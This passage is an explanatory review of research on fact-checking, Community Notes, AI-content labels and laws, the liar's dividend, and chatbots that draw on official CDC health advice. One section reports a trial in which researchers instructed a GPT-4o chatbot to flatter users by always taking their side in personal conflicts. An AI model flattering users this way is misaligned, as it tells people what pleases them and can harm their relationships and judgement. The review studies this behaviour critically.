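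The experiment in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* tested the effect of who fact-checks a post separately from the effect of explaining the fact-check. In 2023, 1,810 Americans saw 18 misleading and 18 accurate posts from X. One group saw no fact-checks. The other three saw a fact-check on every misleading post: one group saw an expert flag without an explanation, another saw a community flag without an explanation, and the third saw a real community note with an explanation. People rated their trust in each fact-check and how misleading they found each post, and the researchers converted both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

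| Fact-check on misleading posts | Average trust in the fact-check | Increase in how misleading people found those posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert flag | 0.59 | 0.071 |
| Community flag | 0.57 | 0.060 |
| Community note with an explanation | 0.63 | 0.096 |

People trusted flags without explanations slightly less when they came from the community than when they came from experts, so the explanations in the notes raised trust, rather than the community's name. Notes were particularly useful when a false post suited the reader's own side. For such posts, Trump supporters' ratings of how misleading they were rose by 0.045 more with a note than with an expert flag.

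But no participants saw an explanation written by experts. Fact-checkers who gave reasons might have earned at least as much trust as the volunteers. The selection also favoured the notes, because all of them had already passed X's bridging test.

Replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust by only 0.005 among participants who said they relied little on fact-checks, the people a platform most needs to win over. The study could not distinguish this increase from zero. Notes also had no clear advantage over expert flags in helping people tell misleading posts from accurate ones. Notes did better on misleading posts, but flags produced a stronger implied truth effect, in which people judge posts without a fact-check to be more accurate, and this offset the notes' lead. The effect helped here only because every misleading post carried a fact-check.

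### Professional and volunteer fact-checking compared

*Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies published between 2022 and 2025. It rates both approaches moderate on trust and impact. On scale, it rates volunteers high and professionals low to moderate. Its summary describes professionals as generally more trusted, which is hard to reconcile with the equal trust ratings.

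The individual studies disagree too. In a German experiment with 123 Facebook users, an invented "Facebook community" was the least credible source. An American experiment with 859 people found no significant difference between a professional fact-checker and community notes in credibility or in reducing false beliefs. Of the 21 studies, more than half were American and 13 concerned Community Notes or Birdwatch. Three researchers agreed on the ratings by discussion, so the ratings summarise their judgement rather than measured effects.

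Volunteers' greater capacity does not guarantee timely corrections. Half of the notes that X published in early 2025 appeared within about 15 hours of the post, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. The average delay is much longer because some notes take days. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 65.7 hours.

Disagreement over institutions could change whether volunteers' notes or fact-checkers' labels do more to reduce belief in false posts. Suppose that a published note cuts belief in a false post by 30% (an invented figure) and that volunteers propose one note per post. If X publishes 71.5% of the notes, as it does for those nearest the neutral point of the trust axis, belief falls by about 21% on average across the posts volunteers cover. If it publishes 11.7%, belief falls by only 3.5%. Fact-checkers' labels cut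 belief by 27.6% in Martel and Rand's experiments. To match their total effect, volunteers would have to cover 1.3 times as many posts as fact-checkers at the higher publication rate and about eight times as many at the lower one. Even if every reader distrusted fact-checkers, so that labels cut belief by only 12.9%, volunteers would need nearly four times the coverage at the lower rate.

One of the reviewed studies found that Cofacts, a Taiwanese volunteer project, had produced 11,747 articles on health, while two professional organisations had produced 418. But corrections help only if they reach readers, and X leaves most notes unpublished. Professional labels may therefore be most worth keeping on subjects such as vaccines, where many readers distrust the professionals but the volunteers cannot agree.

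Brandtzaeg and colleagues recommend hybrid systems, in which volunteers find and annotate posts and professionals check the most serious claims. They infer this from studies of the two approaches, since none of the 21 studies tested a complete hybrid. A hybrid would bring back the experts whom Community Notes allowed sceptics to avoid, although an expert who checks a volunteer's note may provoke less distrust than one who issues a verdict.

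### Notes written by AI

In June 2025 X began letting language models write or help draft Community Notes, which people still rate. For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers about this change and about Community Notes in general. The fact-checkers thought AI could speed up drafting, find existing fact-checks and combine several volunteers' contributions into one balanced note. They worried about invented sources, bias and ignorance of local politics, and many wanted a person to approve every note. They had a professional stake in the matter, because platforms present these systems as a remedy for the failings of professional fact-checking.

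AI writers could help with notes that fail because of their wording. Bozkurt and colleagues cite a small experiment in which people found AI-combined notes more helpful than the best existing ones. A model could also support a correction with hospital records instead of an agency's statement, as in the example of Ruth and Sam. Horne's result on AI warnings for people who distrust news organisations is encouraging too, but he did not test written notes.

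AI writers do not increase the supply of ratings. If they doubled the number of notes and volunteers gave no more ratings than before, the average note would receive half as many ratings as it does now. The typical note would then have about as many as a Greek note currently has. X might publish a smaller share of the drafts, especially in small languages.

Human raters protect readers against one-sided notes better than against false ones. They judge whether a note is helpful, and people on the left and the right may both approve a fluent note with an invented source if its subject isn't political. Before AI writers arrived, experts found 97% of a sample of 205 notes on COVID vaccines accurate, according to the review by Brandtzaeg and colleagues. AI-written notes may not do as well, so X would need to check a random sample of them for accuracy as well as counting how many raters approve.

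## Labels on AI-generated content

A label on AI-generated content indicates only that a machine produced it, whereas fact-checkers and the volunteers who write Community Notes judge whether a post is true. The labelled content may be accurate. The experiments on these labels concern AI directly, so they require less analogy than those on fact-checking. But none of the studies reported here tests whether the labels work differently on people who distrust the labeller.

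### Visible notices and signed provenance data

A visible notice is a sentence, icon or spoken message that people can perceive without special tools. Usually the publisher adds it, though a platform may add one to a post that looks synthetic. Provenance data record a file's origin inside the file itself. The software or camera that makes a picture computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the picture has since changed.

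A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed this exact file, but the signer may still have lied about where the picture came from. A reader therefore has to trust the signer, whoever vouches that the key belongs to that signer, and the program that displays the result. Technology companies fill many of these roles. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, describes Google's work on C2PA, an industry standard for provenance data, and on SynthID, its own digital watermark. Google's partners include Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI. Americans have low confidence in large technology companies, which could lead some people to doubt provenance data too.

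Distrust should matter much less for a notice that a picture is AI-made than for a signature certifying that it is genuine. Suppose a reader thinks a picture is equally likely to be real or AI-made. If she believes the publisher puts AI notices on half of its AI pictures and 1% of its real ones, a picture with a notice is 98% likely to be AI-made. If she thinks the publisher is dishonest and labels only a tenth of its AI pictures, the figure is still 91%, because hardly anyone would label a real picture as AI-made. But if she believes a news agency certifies 95% of genuine pictures and 5% of fakes, a certified picture is 95% likely to be genuine, and if she thinks it certifies 60% of fakes, the figure drops to 61%.

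This reasoning assumes that the publisher labels its own work. When another party applies the label, such as a platform that marks a user's video as AI-made, the audience has to trust that party's judgement and motives.

### Labelling laws in the EU, China and India

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, which gives the amended text, companies that provide generative systems must mark the output in a form that machines can detect. They must also make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. Organisations and professionals that use the systems must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

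The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, gave providers whose systems were already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start adding hidden marks to their output. It did not postpone the requirement for visible labels, which hidden marks cannot replace, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

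A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. The code combines digitally signed metadata with another layer of marking, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

The exemptions limit what a reader can infer from a missing label. Text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and somebody holds editorial responsibility, so newspaper readers have to trust the editor. The Act also excludes people who post deepfakes in a purely personal capacity. Anyone trying to deceive can ignore the rules, and a false post without a label may look more credible as a result, much like the implied truth effect of fact-checkers' labels.

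China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and give platforms a larger role. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an unofficial translation in an archive of AI policy documents, describes visible labels and hidden labels in the file's metadata that identify the service that made the content. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users at one of three levels of certainty. They describe content as AI-generated if they find the label, as possibly AI-generated if they find none but the user declares that AI made it, and as "suspected" if neither applies but they detect traces of AI.

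DeepSeek, Douyin and Xiaohongshu were among the companies that introduced measures to comply with China's labelling rules, according to Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025). Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* summarises an official's claim that labelling has grown rapidly. The official works for the regulator that introduced the rules, so this is weak evidence of success. The rules don't require platforms to run technical detection on every post.

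The "suspected" label could also cast doubt on real footage. China bans the malicious forging, removal or alteration of labels, but state regulators enforce the ban, so it would not reassure someone who thinks the authorities might want an embarrassing video labelled as fake. This risk is hypothetical, but in such a case distrust of the label could protect people.

India's rules came into force on 20 February 2026 and cover audio, images and video, according to Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content* (2026). They require a prominent label and, where technically possible, permanent metadata or another identifier of origin. ThePrint reports that in April the government proposed requiring the label to stay visible throughout the content, so a notice in the first seconds of a video would no longer be enough.

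### What an AI label did to a news article

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested a visible AI label on 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Participants were recruited from randomly selected addresses, which is rare in this field. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For a random half, the article ended with an AI icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report. The text was otherwise the same, so any difference in how the two groups judged it came from the label.

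| Outcome | Effect of the label | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived accuracy of the article | −0.163 | 5 points |
| Interest in learning more about the policy | −0.096 | 4 points |
| Support for the policy | −0.022 (not significant) | 5 points |
| Concern about misinformation in online news | −0.014 (not significant) | 5 points |

The fall in perceived accuracy is small, about 4% of the scale's range, but the label would presumably also make an accurate article seem less accurate. A health agency that labelled a correct AI-drafted leaflet might therefore lose some credibility. Publishers who expect this loss of credibility have a reason to leave the label off.

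The penalty may shrink as people get used to AI. Before reading the article, half the participants read a short explanation of generative AI and how news media use it. The explanation reduced the label's effect on perceived accuracy by 0.160 points, which implies a penalty of roughly 0.24 points without it and 0.08 with it. In 2024, 53% of participants had heard little or nothing about generative AI or were not sure, so the average penalty could well be lower now.

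The label did not make people more worried about misinformation in general, which is some evidence against the fear that labels teach the public to doubt everything. But participants saw one label on one article, and the study did not measure trust in the news or any other institution. Seeing labelled posts for months might have a different effect. Wang and colleagues' label also named ChatGPT, so some of the penalty may reflect opinions of that product.

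### Warnings above a flattering chatbot

People may find a warning label harder to apply when a chatbot is talking to them about their own lives than when they are judging an article somebody else has published. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 2,610 people each discussed with a chatbot, over eight turns, a real conflict they had with another person. The researchers instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

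One group saw no warning, and the others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. The table gives the effects of the two stronger banners compared with no banner, in standard deviations.

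| Outcome | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

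The basic banner had no detectable effect on any outcome measured, so the EU's similar notice is unlikely to protect people against flattery. The result doesn't show that the notice fails at its purpose, which is to stop people from mistaking a machine for a person, because these participants probably knew they were talking to AI.

The stronger warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot and hardly changed its influence on them, although the contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The effect on people's belief that they were in the right (−0.09) was close to the effect on perceived objectivity (−0.11). The confidence interval for the first effect extends to −0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about, so a modest benefit is possible. The evidence against a benefit for repairing the conflict is firmer,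 at least for the banner that mentioned harms, where the interval excludes any improvement larger than 0.09.

Lower trust did not protect people much, which weakens the usual argument that labels help people calibrate their trust. Martel and Rand similarly found that people who said they distrusted fact-checkers still heeded their labels. In both cases, what people said about a source was a poor guide to how much it influenced them.

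Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the chatbot's behaviour instead, such as by having it ask questions before it takes the user's side. They did not test this against the warnings, but they cite earlier experiments in which people who talked to a flattering chatbot became less willing to repair a conflict than people who talked to one that didn't flatter them. A less flattering model wouldn't depend on users believing a warning, so it looks like the better safeguard at any level of trust, provided users don't leave for a chatbot that still flatters them. They might, since the same experiments found that people tend to prefer flattery.

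### The liar's dividend

AI-generated content can also do harm when people mistake real content for it. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2019 for the benefit that a public figure gets by dismissing real evidence as fake. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians get this benefit, in five experiments with 15,287 Americans between 2021 and 2022. Participants read or watched a real report of embarrassing remarks by one of four former politicians, two from each party. In four of the experiments, they then saw either no response from the politician or a response, written by the researchers, that falsely called the report misinformation. One version of the response stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

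After written reports, support for the politician rose by 0.17 standard deviations with the first version and 0.21 with the second. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. The claims also worked on supporters of the other party, so the dividend did not depend on partisan loyalty.

The effect on belief is less certain. In the fifth experiment, 44% of people who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remarks, compared with 36% of those who saw one claim and 35% of those who saw the other. The earlier experiments found no significant change, but they asked a vaguer question. Some voters may reward a politician for fighting back even if they don't believe the denial.

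The claims mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests, run just after the November 2022 elections, found a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations. The experiments were done before convincing video generators were widely available, so the result may not hold today.

Deepfakes may also have added less to the problem than the term implies. In the third experiment, claiming misinformation earned more support than apologizing (by 0.10 standard deviations), but its advantage over an ordinary denial, which politicians have always been able to make, was too small to distinguish from zero. In a further experiment, fact-checking eliminated the gain, so it may work less well among people who distrust fact-checkers.

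*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found a much larger effect for video. In early 2024, 182 people in Germany, mostly students, watched real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, then read either a claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology. They rated the politicians' leadership at about 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology.

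However, an apology for being drunk at work confirms the accusation, while Schiff and colleagues compared claims about video with saying nothing. In Grohmann and colleagues' analysis, people taking the video for a fake explains only 0.20 of the 1.22-point gap. Much of the rest may be the effect of confessing.

Neither study found that one false claim of misinformation lowers trust in the media compared with silence, nor did the German experiment find a drop compared with an apology. In Schiff and colleagues' third experiment, trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, perhaps because an apology shows that the reporters were right. Only 23% to 33% of their participants who saw no response trusted the media, so there was little trust to lose.

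### Distrust of the labeller

The nearest evidence on trust comes from the German experiment, in which people who thought the real video was fake also tended to trust the media less (a correlation of −0.20). This link is weak and could run in either direction. It is consistent with distrustful people being easier to persuade that real evidence is fake, but the experiment included no labels.

Wang and colleagues did not report results by trust in the publisher, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not report them by trust in whoever wrote the banner. Each study also tested a single population, so neither measured differences between countries. Horne found that people who distrusted news organisations responded best to warnings from an AI tool, but that experiment compared sources of warnings on false posts and did not test labels on AI-made content.

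Until someone runs such a test, the strongest case for concern is about provenance data on genuine recordings. If a news organisation signs a video of a politician's misconduct, the signature should reassure people who trust the organisation. But the people most likely to think the video is a deepfake may be those who suspect the organisation of faking it.

Wider use of provenance data could also make unsigned evidence easier to dismiss. Suppose half of all disputed videos are genuine and no fake carries a valid signature. If 5% of genuine videos are signed, an unsigned one is 49% likely to be genuine, so the missing signature is almost no evidence of fakery. If 80% are signed, the figure falls to 17%. A bystander who films police violence on an old phone would then face more doubt than today, and an official could cite the missing signature to dismiss the video.

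Two changes might help. Platforms could tell viewers that many genuine recordings have no provenance data, which would make it harder for a liar to dismiss a real recording because it lacks a signature. News organisations whose audiences distrust each other could also each examine the original recording and sign it, so that most viewers would trust at least one signer. This would apply bridging to evidence. It would be slow, though, and rival organisations might refuse to sign a video that embarrasses their own side.

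## Chatbots that rely on official health advice

Developers can make a chatbot follow, quote or link to official advice when users ask medical questions. This safeguard relies on an institution, as a news organisation's signature on a video does. It can fail because users distrust the institution or because the institution is wrong. Both have happened to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, so its vaccine advice is a useful test. The best evidence comes from an experiment that measured how people react to official text without a chatbot, and a benchmark that measured how well models reproduce official text without any users. Neither study tested the whole safeguard, so conclusions about it are inferences.

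A failure of this approach would affect many people. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, found that one in three American adults had used AI chatbots for health advice. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to the Center for Global Development.

### What the CDC changed

Until 19 November 2025, the CDC's page on autism and vaccines stated that studies had found no link between the two. The new text says that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", and that health authorities have ignored studies that support a link. Since 1998, researchers in seven countries have carried out 40 high-quality studies covering 5.6 million people and found no link, according to *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, from CIDRAP, an infectious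 disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime anti-vaccine activist, personally ordered the change (Swenson, 2025, *Kennedy admits that he personally ordered CDC to update website on vaccines*). Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer in August, told CIDRAP that the agency's scientists had no part in it. The health department's spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that the new page reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". According to CBS News, the page kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk added, because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy.

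The CDC then shortened its list of recommended childhood vaccines. In December 2025 its advisory panel voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B dose for every newborn (KFF, *CDC Vaccine Panel Ends Universal Hepatitis B Recommendation*, 2025). In January 2026 the agency dropped six shots from the schedule, including those for flu and rotavirus, and told parents to consult their doctors about them. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), a professional body for children's doctors, kept the old schedule, and at least 19 states said they would follow the AAP instead of the CDC (Axios, *Trump's vaccine changes pit doctors against the government*). Many pediatricians no longer send families to the CDC for information, and some now write their own (Brown, *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, 2026).

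Since then it has been hard to identify the official advice. In March a federal court blocked the new schedule on procedural rather than medical grounds (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026). In August President Trump signed an executive order that recommends fewer vaccines for most children and asks parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. On 6 October a government lawyer complained to an appeals court that the March ruling was keeping the advisory panel from meeting (Raymond, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). A developer who had told a chatbot to follow the official schedule would have had to choose between a blocked schedule, a presidential order and the AAP's list, which was official policy in some states.

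Not all of the CDC's advice got worse. An autism researcher told The Transmitter that, apart from the vaccine update, most of the agency's information on autism was accurate and helpful. The measles and polio vaccines stayed on the schedule. But the public judges the agency as a whole. In a 2026 poll from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 50% of Americans trusted the CDC, while 66% trusted state public health agencies and 70% trusted local ones. A parent who no longer trusts the CDC at all will also ignore the pages that are still accurate.

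### How readers reacted to the new text

*CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (Böhm, Schneider and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports an online experiment that tested the two versions of the page on 2,989 American adults. One group read the old text, which stated that there is no link. Another read the new text, which refers to what studies "have not ruled out" and what authorities have "ignored". A control group read neither. Everyone then rated statements about vaccines, science and government on a seven-point scale.

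People who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated, and trusted the CDC less. They were also more inclined towards conspiracy theories and selective use of research. The effects were similar whatever people's politics, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*.

The experiment does not show that official text influences people whether or not they trust the agency. Party is a poor stand-in for trust at the moment, because Republicans and Democrats differed little in their trust in federal information in the 2026 AP-NORC poll. Two groups with nearly the same trust would react similarly even if trust strongly affected their reactions.

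On average, the same text made readers more worried about vaccines and less confident in the agency that published it. If the pattern holds for chatbots that quote the CDC, a false passage would put some users off vaccines and make them less likely to believe the agency's sound advice on measles doses.

The experiment is a limited guide to the effects of chatbots. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) explains that participants answered straight after reading and reported intentions about their own vaccination, not their children's. They also could not ask questions, whereas a chatbot would paraphrase the text, perhaps add to it, and answer the user's doubts. The experiment did not test whether chatbots can make hesitant people more willing to vaccinate.

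Many people's views on vaccines could still change. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) reports that in April 2025, 63% of American adults had heard the claim that the measles vaccine has been proven to cause autism, but fewer than 5% called it definitely true. Most thought it was "probably" true or "probably" false. KFF also found that when official guidance changes, people online present the change as proof that the earlier statements were lies. A chatbot that reversed its answer overnight would give them another change to present this way.

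### How official text reaches a chatbot's answer

A model learns from text collected up to some date, so on its own it may repeat outdated advice or invent advice. Retrieval-augmented generation reduces both problems. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the most relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's prompt before the model answers.

Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, tested this on British public health guidance. They started with 687 government documents, already split into 5,358 passages with their headings attached, and with 7,929 multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from those passages. The search program ranked the passages in two ways, by similarity of meaning and by shared keywords, and combined the rankings in a score:

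score = *α* / (60 + *r*ₘ) + (1 − *α*) / (60 + *r*ₖ)

Here *r*ₘ is a passage's rank by meaning, *r*ₖ is its rank by keywords and *α* is the weight on meaning, which was 0.75 in the best system. A passage that ranks first by meaning and fourth by keywords scores 0.0162, just ahead of one that ranks third by meaning and first by keywords (0.0160). Both terms measure how well the passage fits the question, not whether it is true. The best system found the right passage among its top ten 99% of the time.

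| Who answered | Official passages supplied | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People making quick use of a search engine | No | 88% |
| GPT-4.5, the best model without retrieval | No | 92.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B, a very small model | Yes | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a small model | Yes | 97.9% |
| MedGemma-27B, a medical model | Yes | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, the model that wrote the questions | Yes | 99.5% |

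Ten of the eleven models beat the human score when given the documents, and small free models with the documents did better than a much larger one without them. This is a very good result for a health agency with a modest budget. The models are now old, and newer ones would presumably need the documents less.

But "correct" here means that the answer matches the guidance, because the questions came from the guidance. If a government made one passage in fifty false and somebody generated new questions from the new text, a chatbot that followed the guidance would still score 99%. A chatbot that answered from the evidence and contradicted the false passages would score about 97% and look worse.

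The same problem affects free-form answers, which are closer to what a chatbot's users see. On 760 questions without answer options, the larger models usually covered the key points, but even the best of them gave answers that Feldman and colleagues' test counted as "faithful" only 64% of the time. An answer failed if it added any claim not in the reference passage, though some of the added claims came from other official passages. Staying within a sound passage keeps a chatbot from making things up. But if the test had used the CDC's new page, a chatbot would have passed by repeating the page and failed if it also mentioned the 40 studies.

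Feldman and colleagues rightly point out that when an agency revises its documents in an outbreak, the chatbot's answers will follow without retraining. A change for the worse reaches users just as quickly. A chatbot that read the CDC's live page could have changed its answer on autism on 19 November 2025 without a decision by anyone at the company.

The chatbot might also have contradicted itself. Feldman and colleagues' method attaches the headings to each passage, so the model would have received a passage headed "Vaccines do not cause autism" whose first lines disputed it. Nobody has tested how a model responds to such a passage. The chatbot's answer could depend on which part of the page the search program returned.

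### What chatbots answered after the change

No published study appears to have asked the same chatbots the same questions before and after the CDC rewrote its page. The closest thing is an informal test described in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026). In October 2026, staff at CHIBE, a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked ChatGPT the kind of questions a hesitant parent might ask. Pennsylvania had recorded more than 1,000 measles cases by that month.

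ChatGPT answered that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism. It did not follow the CDC on this point, where the agency was wrong, but it did cite the agency's correct recommendation of two measles doses, the first at 12 to 15 months and the second at 4 to 6 years.

This is encouraging, but it was one test of one product, and it does not show why ChatGPT answered as it did. OpenAI may have told the model how to treat official sources. Or the model may have learned from decades of text in which the CDC and other sources agreed that there is no link, in which case the protection could weaken as newer text enters the training data. An audit of five chatbots found about half of their medical answers inaccurate or incomplete, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. But it took place in February 2025, nine months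 before the change, so it cannot show how chatbots responded to it.

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that promises "simple answers only from official government sources". Its health answers cite the agencies that Kennedy runs. The physician and journalist Céline Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and it got some right and some wrong (Gounder, in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI could free people from "medical tyranny" and might contradict officials who recommend a vaccine, which a chatbot restricted to official sources is poorly suited to do.

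Some users directly question the official sources that chatbots cite. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik et al., 2026) compiles more than a million posts from conversations on X that involved the chatbot Grok, from March to October 2025. Vaccine safety was among the most common subjects. In one conversation, Grok cited CDC data on the side effects of thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, and the user asked whether the CDC was reliable. Grok replied that the agency had a strong record but had lost some people's trust during COVID. That answer was reasonable at the time, but a month or two later it would have left out the most important fact.

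Chatbots' reliance on official bodies can also be concentrated in one country. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested which mental health treatments models recommend. The models cited the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 19.9% of their answers, rising to 45% of answers about medical procedures, and cited other countries' regulators in fewer than 0.1%. The word after "FDA" was "approved" or "cleared" nine times out of ten. The FDA belongs to the same health department as the CDC. If its approvals became unreliable, the models' answers would include few references to other regulators, and users in other countries would be depending on an agency that is not accountable to them.

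### Three designs in two situations

A developer could make a chatbot follow the health agency's advice, follow the wider scientific evidence, or present the dispute and let the user decide. The safest choice depends on whether the agency is reliable and, separately, on whether people trust it.

Suppose that 100 people each ask a chatbot a yes-or-no health question. In one country, the health agency is right 98% of the time, but only 40 people trust it. In another, the agency is right 40% of the time on this subject, and 80 people trust it. The first chatbot follows the agency and persuades only the people who trust the agency. The second weighs the wider evidence and is right 90% of the time in both countries, and 50 people act on its answer. The third presents the agency's position and the opposite one without judging between them, and everyone picks the side they trust. The table shows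 the number of people who act on a right answer minus the number who act on a wrong one.

| Design | Reliable agency, distrusted | Unreliable agency, trusted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the agency | +38 | −16 |
| Follow the wider evidence | +40 | +40 |
| Present the dispute | −19 | −12 |

Presenting the dispute does badly in both countries because it leaves the decision to people's existing trust. In the first country, 60 people reject an agency that is nearly always right, and in the second, 80 accept one that is usually wrong. The losses would be smaller with real users, since not all of them would pick a side and some would ask a doctor. But Böhm and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the worry. The CDC's new text presented a settled question as disputed, and it left people less willing to get vaccinated.

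When the agency is reliable, the level of trust can change which strategy scores higher. Following the agency scores 96 multiplied by the share of people who trust it, so it beats following the wider evidence once trust passes about 42%. At 40% trust it loses narrowly, but that result assumes that distrustful people ignore the agency entirely. Martel and Rand found that people who distrusted fact-checkers still responded to their labels, roughly half as much as the average participant. If distrustful users acted on the agency's answer half as often as trusting ones, following the agency would score +67 at 40% trust, well above the wider evidence.

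If the agency is unreliable, using the wider evidence is better at every level of trust. Following the agency loses 0.2 points for every person who trusts it, so more trust means more harm. A developer therefore needs to know whether the agency is reliable before a poll about trust is useful. Declining trust alone is a weak reason to stop following a reliable agency.

The example assumes that a chatbot can weigh the evidence well. If it were right only 70% of the time, it would score +20, which is worse than the reliable agency but still much better than the unreliable one.

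In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a work conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as how common a disease was, and one source backed its claim with statistics that could not be true. When asked to review that claim alone, the models often spotted the flaw, though they rarely did in one of the three subjects. When they had to combine the sources, they largely stopped noticing it. Adding impossible statistics to a plausible method increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did.

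Telling the models to check the numbers made them rely less on valid statistics too. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which slightly overstates the effect. Given a checklist of the exact flaws to look for, Claude Opus 4.5 reduced its reliance on the impossible statistics by 0.39 and on the valid ones by 0.18, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the source and 1 means adopting its figure. But a developer would have to know the flaws in advance to write such a checklist, and the checklist did not help every model. Newer models may do better.

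A chatbot's answers also depend on which sites it can read. A study of more than 4,000 websites, summarised by KFF, found that 60% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI company's crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Companies may give misinformation sites less weight, but a chatbot told to consult every available source would start from a sample skewed towards them.

The best design also depends on the kind of question. The evidence answers whether vaccines cause autism, but whether to give a hepatitis B dose to every newborn, or only to those whose mothers test positive, also depends on costs, risks and how well a health system finds those mothers. A parent in Pennsylvania asking about the hepatitis B dose may need to hear that the CDC and the AAP disagree, because the pediatrician may follow one and a relative may quote the other. Böhm's co-author Lau Lilleholt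 Harpviken told the University of Copenhagen that authorities should communicate uncertainty in proportion to the whole body of knowledge. A chatbot could do this by combining two of the designs, naming both positions and then stating how much evidence supports each. Nobody has compared this mixed design with the others.

### Recognising when an official page has gone wrong

A developer who follows an agency until it becomes unreliable needs a way to tell when that happens. The CDC reversed the conclusion on its page without a new body of research, the agency's own scientists had no part in the change, and professional societies objected within a day. These warning signs don't prove an error, but a program that compares versions of a page could detect the reversal and flag it for medical reviewers before the chatbot adopts the new text.

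Agencies also reverse their guidance for good reason, sometimes in the middle of an outbreak, and a chatbot that held back every reversal for review would keep giving the old advice in the meantime. The review would have to take only hours, and the company would have to pay doctors to be on call.

Alternatively, the chatbot could treat advice as settled only where independent bodies agree, such as the CDC, the AAP and a foreign health agency. This is a little like bridging, but it requires agreement between institutions instead of raters. Under this rule, the chatbot would have kept the measles schedule and rejected the new autism text. The rule would give no answer on schedules where countries reasonably differ. The health department's spokesman told Axios that the AAP's lawsuit over the schedule served its corporate donors, and people who believe this will still think a chatbot that prefers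 the AAP to the CDC has taken a side.

Either way, the company ends up judging the government's health advice, although few Americans have much confidence in large technology companies. It would at least help if the company published its rule for overriding an official page before applying it, and showed users the page, the date it changed and the reason for departing from it. Böhm's team similarly recommends that health authorities document new messages openly and test them before release.

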